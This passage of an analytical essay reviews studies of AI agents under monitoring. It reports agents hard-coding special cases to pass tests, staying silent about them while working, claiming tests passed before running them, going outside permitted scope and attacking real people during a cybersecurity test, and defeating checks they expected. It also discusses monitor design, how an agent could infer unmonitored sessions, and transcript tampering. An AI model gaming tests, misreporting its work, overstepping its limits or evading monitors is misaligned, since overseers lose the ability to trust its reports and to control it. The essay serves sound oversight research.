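Each run in Ghosh's experiment ended when a submission passed. Ghosh then asked the same model to report what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. In all 55 cheats from the first full study, the model named the special case in its report. Sonnet wrote in one report that it had hard-coded a result "even though my own brute force says it should be True".

The models rarely mentioned their special cases while working. Sonnet did so in none of its 47 cheats, Opus in none of 5 and Haiku in 2 of 3. Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text during the task, and Anthropic's interface left out their private reasoning, so their silence isn't quite concealment. A notice that an AI reviewer would check the whole transcript made Sonnet cheat less, but eight of its 47 cheats came after it read the notice, and it mentioned none of them.

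The perfect score for honesty when asked doesn't carry over to other settings. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines cybersecurity tests in which models went outside the permitted scope. When researchers asked about it, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

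Several differences could account for this. A special case is a specific piece of code, so a report on the code that omits it is clearly incomplete. The limits of a hacking exercise are easier to misread, and AISI thinks that some models may have misunderstood them. Ghosh also asked the question after the submission had passed, and began by stating that the task was finished, so confessing appeared to have no downside for the model. Asking for a report takes little effort and is worth doing, but a report that mentions no problems is weak evidence that there were none.

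### The judge and the record

Ghosh compared two ways of catching the 55 cheats. In the first, a separate copy of Sonnet 5.5 acted as a judge and read either the full record or only the agent's final report. In the second, a program applied fixed rules to the signed record, the changed files and the network counts.

| Method | Cheats caught | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the full record | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
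| Judge reading only the final report | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Fixed rules | 27 of 55 | 5 of 202 |

The experiment didn't support Ghosh's prediction that the record would catch cheats that the judge missed. A program can easily search a solution for a test's values, but many special cases didn't contain them, and recognizing those cases takes some understanding of the code. Most of the flags on honest runs weren't errors, because some agents had tried to use the network and others had tailored their code to a normal problem whose test turned out to be faulty too.

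The judge did so well from the final report because the agents disclosed their misconduct in it. If an agent disclosed less, the judge would have to rely on the record, and the record would have to be genuine. In three of Sonnet's runs, a temporary change to a test appeared in the signed record but not in the final files.

Ghosh first used scripted agents, with no model behind them, to test what happens when an agent can edit the judge's evidence. After a script altered the copy of the transcript stored on the agent's side, a simple keyword program standing in for the judge missed the violation. The signed record still contained it. Because the behavior was scripted, the test doesn't show how often real agents would alter their transcripts.

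Ghosh then ran Sonnet on 40 problems with its transcript in a file it could edit. In half of the runs, Ghosh told Sonnet in the prompt where the file was and that a reviewer would read the transcript. Sonnet didn't tamper with it in any of the 40 runs, so the true rate of tampering is probably below 9%. None of its commands mentioned the transcript's folder, so it seems never to have considered the opportunity. Qin and colleagues had found that most agents can alter their traces when they have full access, so the result reflects Sonnet's inclination to tamper rather than its ability.

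The same 40 runs included one cheat, which the judge caught but the fixed rules missed, and one attempt to use the network, which only the operating system's counter detected. In five runs, Sonnet wrote a report claiming that the tests had passed when it hadn't yet run them, then corrected the report after they failed. The judge didn't flag these early claims, which were preserved only in the record of tool calls. Ghosh concludes that the judge should read the signed record, and that fixed rules can't replace the judge.

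Ghosh registered most of the hypotheses in advance and reported the ones that failed, which makes the results more credible than those of most experiments this size. But the experiments cover only short, single-function problems, one company's models and one wording of each notice. The judge was the same model as most of the agents it judged, and might do worse with agents from other developers.

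### Where a notice changed very little

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, January 2026) reported a result that looks like the opposite of Ghosh's. Mehta gave 11 models multiple-choice questions that contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a tag marking that answer as verified, and recorded whether the models mentioned the hint in their written reasoning.

With an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. When Mehta added a note that their reasoning was "being monitored and logged for research purposes" and asked them to make it accurate, they mentioned the hint in 21.8%, a difference well within chance. The change varied by model, with the rate rising from 7% to 15% for Claude Opus 4 and falling from 2% to 0.5% for GPT-5.2.

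Stronger wording helped a little at most. In a further experiment with a subset of the models, the rate was 33.2% with the basic notice, 30.5% with an announcement that a safety researcher would review the reasoning, and 39.1% with a warning that hidden influences would lead to a flag. Combining all the wordings gave 39.5%. With about 220 trials per wording, even that gain of 6.3 percentage points could easily be chance.

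When Mehta asked afterwards whether the models had noticed a hint, they said yes in 99.4% of the ordinary trials. This doesn't prove deliberate omission, contrary to Mehta's conclusion, because the question itself suggested that there was a hint, and Mehta didn't report asking it of models that had seen none. In a related test, models told to look for hints reported them in 68.2% of questions that contained none.

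The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest, because they measured different things. Ghosh counted how often an agent did something objectionable, and Mehta counted how often a model volunteered information. Ghosh's result on volunteering was as poor as Mehta's, since Sonnet mentioned none of its cheats, with or without the notice about the AI reviewer.

It also isn't obvious that a model ought to mention a hint. A model that sees a tag, recognizes that it is wrong and answers correctly has little to disclose. Across Mehta's main trials, models answered correctly without mentioning the hint 2,101 times, and followed it without mentioning it only 382 times. A notice can encourage a model to meet an observer's standards, but only if those standards are clear. "Don't cheat on the tests" is a much clearer standard than "report everything that might have influenced you".

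Mehta's notice didn't improve the answers either. In one experiment, models followed the misleading hint in 29.5% of trials without the notice and 35.0% with it. But following a hint doesn't break any rules, and a model fooled by the hint can't correct its mistake just because someone is watching.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, measured writing style. They ran 100 debates in which four copies of GPT-5.2 discussed whether AI is conscious, and varied what the prompt said about observers. For each debate they calculated how much the variety of words increased between the first round and the last:

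| What the agents were told | Increase in word variety |
|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating the session | 24.9% |
| Someone unspecified is monitoring and evaluating it | 24.2% |
| An automated AI system is monitoring and evaluating it, with no humans | 22.2% |
| Nobody is monitoring it | 20.6% |
| Researchers are the audience, but nobody is monitoring | 17.7% |

Only the top and bottom rows differ significantly from each other. The difference between monitoring by researchers and no monitoring, the most relevant comparison here, isn't significant. The difference between human and automated observers isn't significant either, though Covas and Hidalgo Toledo use it to warn about letting AI systems audit other AI systems. Agents with an audience wrote messages about 3% longer, and the tone didn't change under any condition. The experiment suggests that telling a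 model about observers can slightly change how it writes. It can't show whether the agents would have followed a rule, because it gave them none.

### When a model suspects monitoring anyway

Hiding a monitor's existence matters only if the agent wouldn't otherwise expect one. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Jalilifard, Raimundo and Rocha (2026), in *Opening the Box Changes the Cat*, found that in rare cases models infer from indirect signs that something is monitoring their reasoning.

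Suspicion can affect a model's behavior in different ways. In the tests with the reported outage, *Propensities Please* found that, before the additional training, the model never cheated in responses where it doubted the report. A model that suspects a hidden observer has a reason to behave. But a model can also suspect that its whole situation is artificial, which removes a different reason for restraint.

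Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident of the latter kind. During an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Suspecting a test didn't make the model careful. In replications, it frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it told researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

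If overseers don't tell an agent whether it is monitored, it therefore has to guess, and they don't control what it guesses. An agent that already expects constant surveillance gains almost nothing from learning that a monitor exists, but one that wrongly believes nobody will ever look may break rules it would have followed after a one-sentence notice. This is a much weaker argument against hiding details, such as which sessions a reviewer will check.

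### Silence, a true notice and a false one

凤凰网科技 reported that OpenAI found its agents wrote markedly less reasoning when it truthfully told them a monitor was watching. This could deprive the monitor of its best evidence, an effect that the cheating figures don't measure. Ghosh cites earlier research in which a monitor that read an agent's reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only actions and outputs.

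Agents' written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring even without a notice. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. A fall in detected violations could mean that agents are behaving better or that the monitor has less to read, so a company that adds a notice should measure how much its agents write before and after.

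| What the agent is told | Likely effect on its conduct | What the overseers risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Depends on what it already suspects | Violations by an agent that expects no review |
| That it is monitored, truthfully | Fewer violations, at least where the rules are clear | Less written reasoning |
| That it is monitored, falsely | Probably the same, until it learns the truth | No evidence after a violation, and less trust in later notices |
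| That it is not monitored, falsely | More violations in some models, none in others | Less trust in any later promise of privacy |

A false claim of monitoring can deter an agent, which can't directly tell it from a true one, but it provides no evidence of what the agent did. It can also backfire. In the Hugging Face incident, agents kept attacking systems to defeat a check they expected but that didn't exist.

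How a company distributes its notices matters as well as whether they are true. Suppose it monitors a share $r$ of its sessions. If it puts a notice in exactly those sessions, an agent that knows this practice can work out that

$$P(\text{monitored} \mid \text{notice}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{monitored} \mid \text{no notice}) = 0.$$

If a company puts a monitoring notice only in the sessions it monitors, every notice is true, but an agent can infer from a missing notice that nobody is watching. If the company instead puts "This session is monitored" in every session, an informed agent learns nothing from it, because the probability that the session is monitored is $r$ both before and after reading it.

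Including a truthful description of the policy in every prompt avoids both problems, for example "The company records every session and reviews a random 5%."

### Whether to deceive a model about oversight

In *Being honest with AIs*, a Redwood Research essay, Lukas Finnveden mostly argues for more honesty but defends some deception. An agent with false beliefs about the measures that constrain it will find them harder to subvert. Tests often depend on false premises too, because researchers can't give an agent a real opportunity to seize power just to see what it does when it believes it has one. Ghosh's private shell is a mild example, since a truthful description would have defeated its purpose.

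The main argument against deceiving AI systems is that people may one day need an AI system to believe them. Finnveden is concerned with systems whose goals differ from ours but that might accept a deal, such as revealing those goals in exchange for a reward. Such a system has good reason to distrust its developer, who controls its memory and inputs and regularly puts it in made-up situations. If every earlier offer was an experiment, the system will probably assume that a real offer is one too.

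Lies about monitoring undermine promises of confidentiality more directly than other lies do. One situation in which Finnveden wants developers to stay honest is research into AI welfare, where they might promise a model that only a small group of people will see certain answers. A model that has learned from earlier tests that "not recorded" meant "recorded" has little reason to believe that promise.

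If some AI systems have interests that count morally, deceiving them could also be wrong in itself. Finnveden discusses this only briefly, but thinks deception about safety measures can still be acceptable if the developer otherwise tries to treat its systems well. Finnveden suggests telling some copies of the model about the deception and letting them object.

Finnveden suggests a compromise that makes the model uncertain instead of deceiving it. The developer would tell the model that some of what it has seen about its safety measures is false, without saying which parts. Finnveden expects this to bring most of the benefit. That seems right for protecting the details of oversight, since an agent that can't trust its information about a monitor can't safely plan around the monitor. For tests, it seems doubtful. In the outage experiment, the responses that doubted the report were the ones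 without any cheating, so a general warning could hide the behavior researchers were looking for.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) sets out rules for an imaginary company. The company would reserve a pair of special tags for statements that the model can rely on, and promise not to lie between them. Filters would keep users from typing the tags, the company would log each use, and a compliance officer would review the log every quarter. The policy would still allow false statements between the tags in the text used for initial training, and in adversarial tests of models trained to expect them. Outside the tags, the company could still run deceptive experiments, but it couldn't make false offers of cooperation to a model that didn't know the policy.

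These rules would allow Ghosh's description of the private shell, because it wasn't inside the tags and didn't offer the model a deal. Ordinary monitoring notices wouldn't normally be tagged either, since Forethought wants the tags to be rare. Models would have to judge such notices by how truthful the company's past notices had been.

That record is partly public. Ghosh published the exact wording of the false description along with the results, so later models may learn from their training data that a shell described as unrecorded was recorded. The same paper also reports that the sentence "This session is recorded" was true, so a model that reads the paper has no reason to doubt that sentence.
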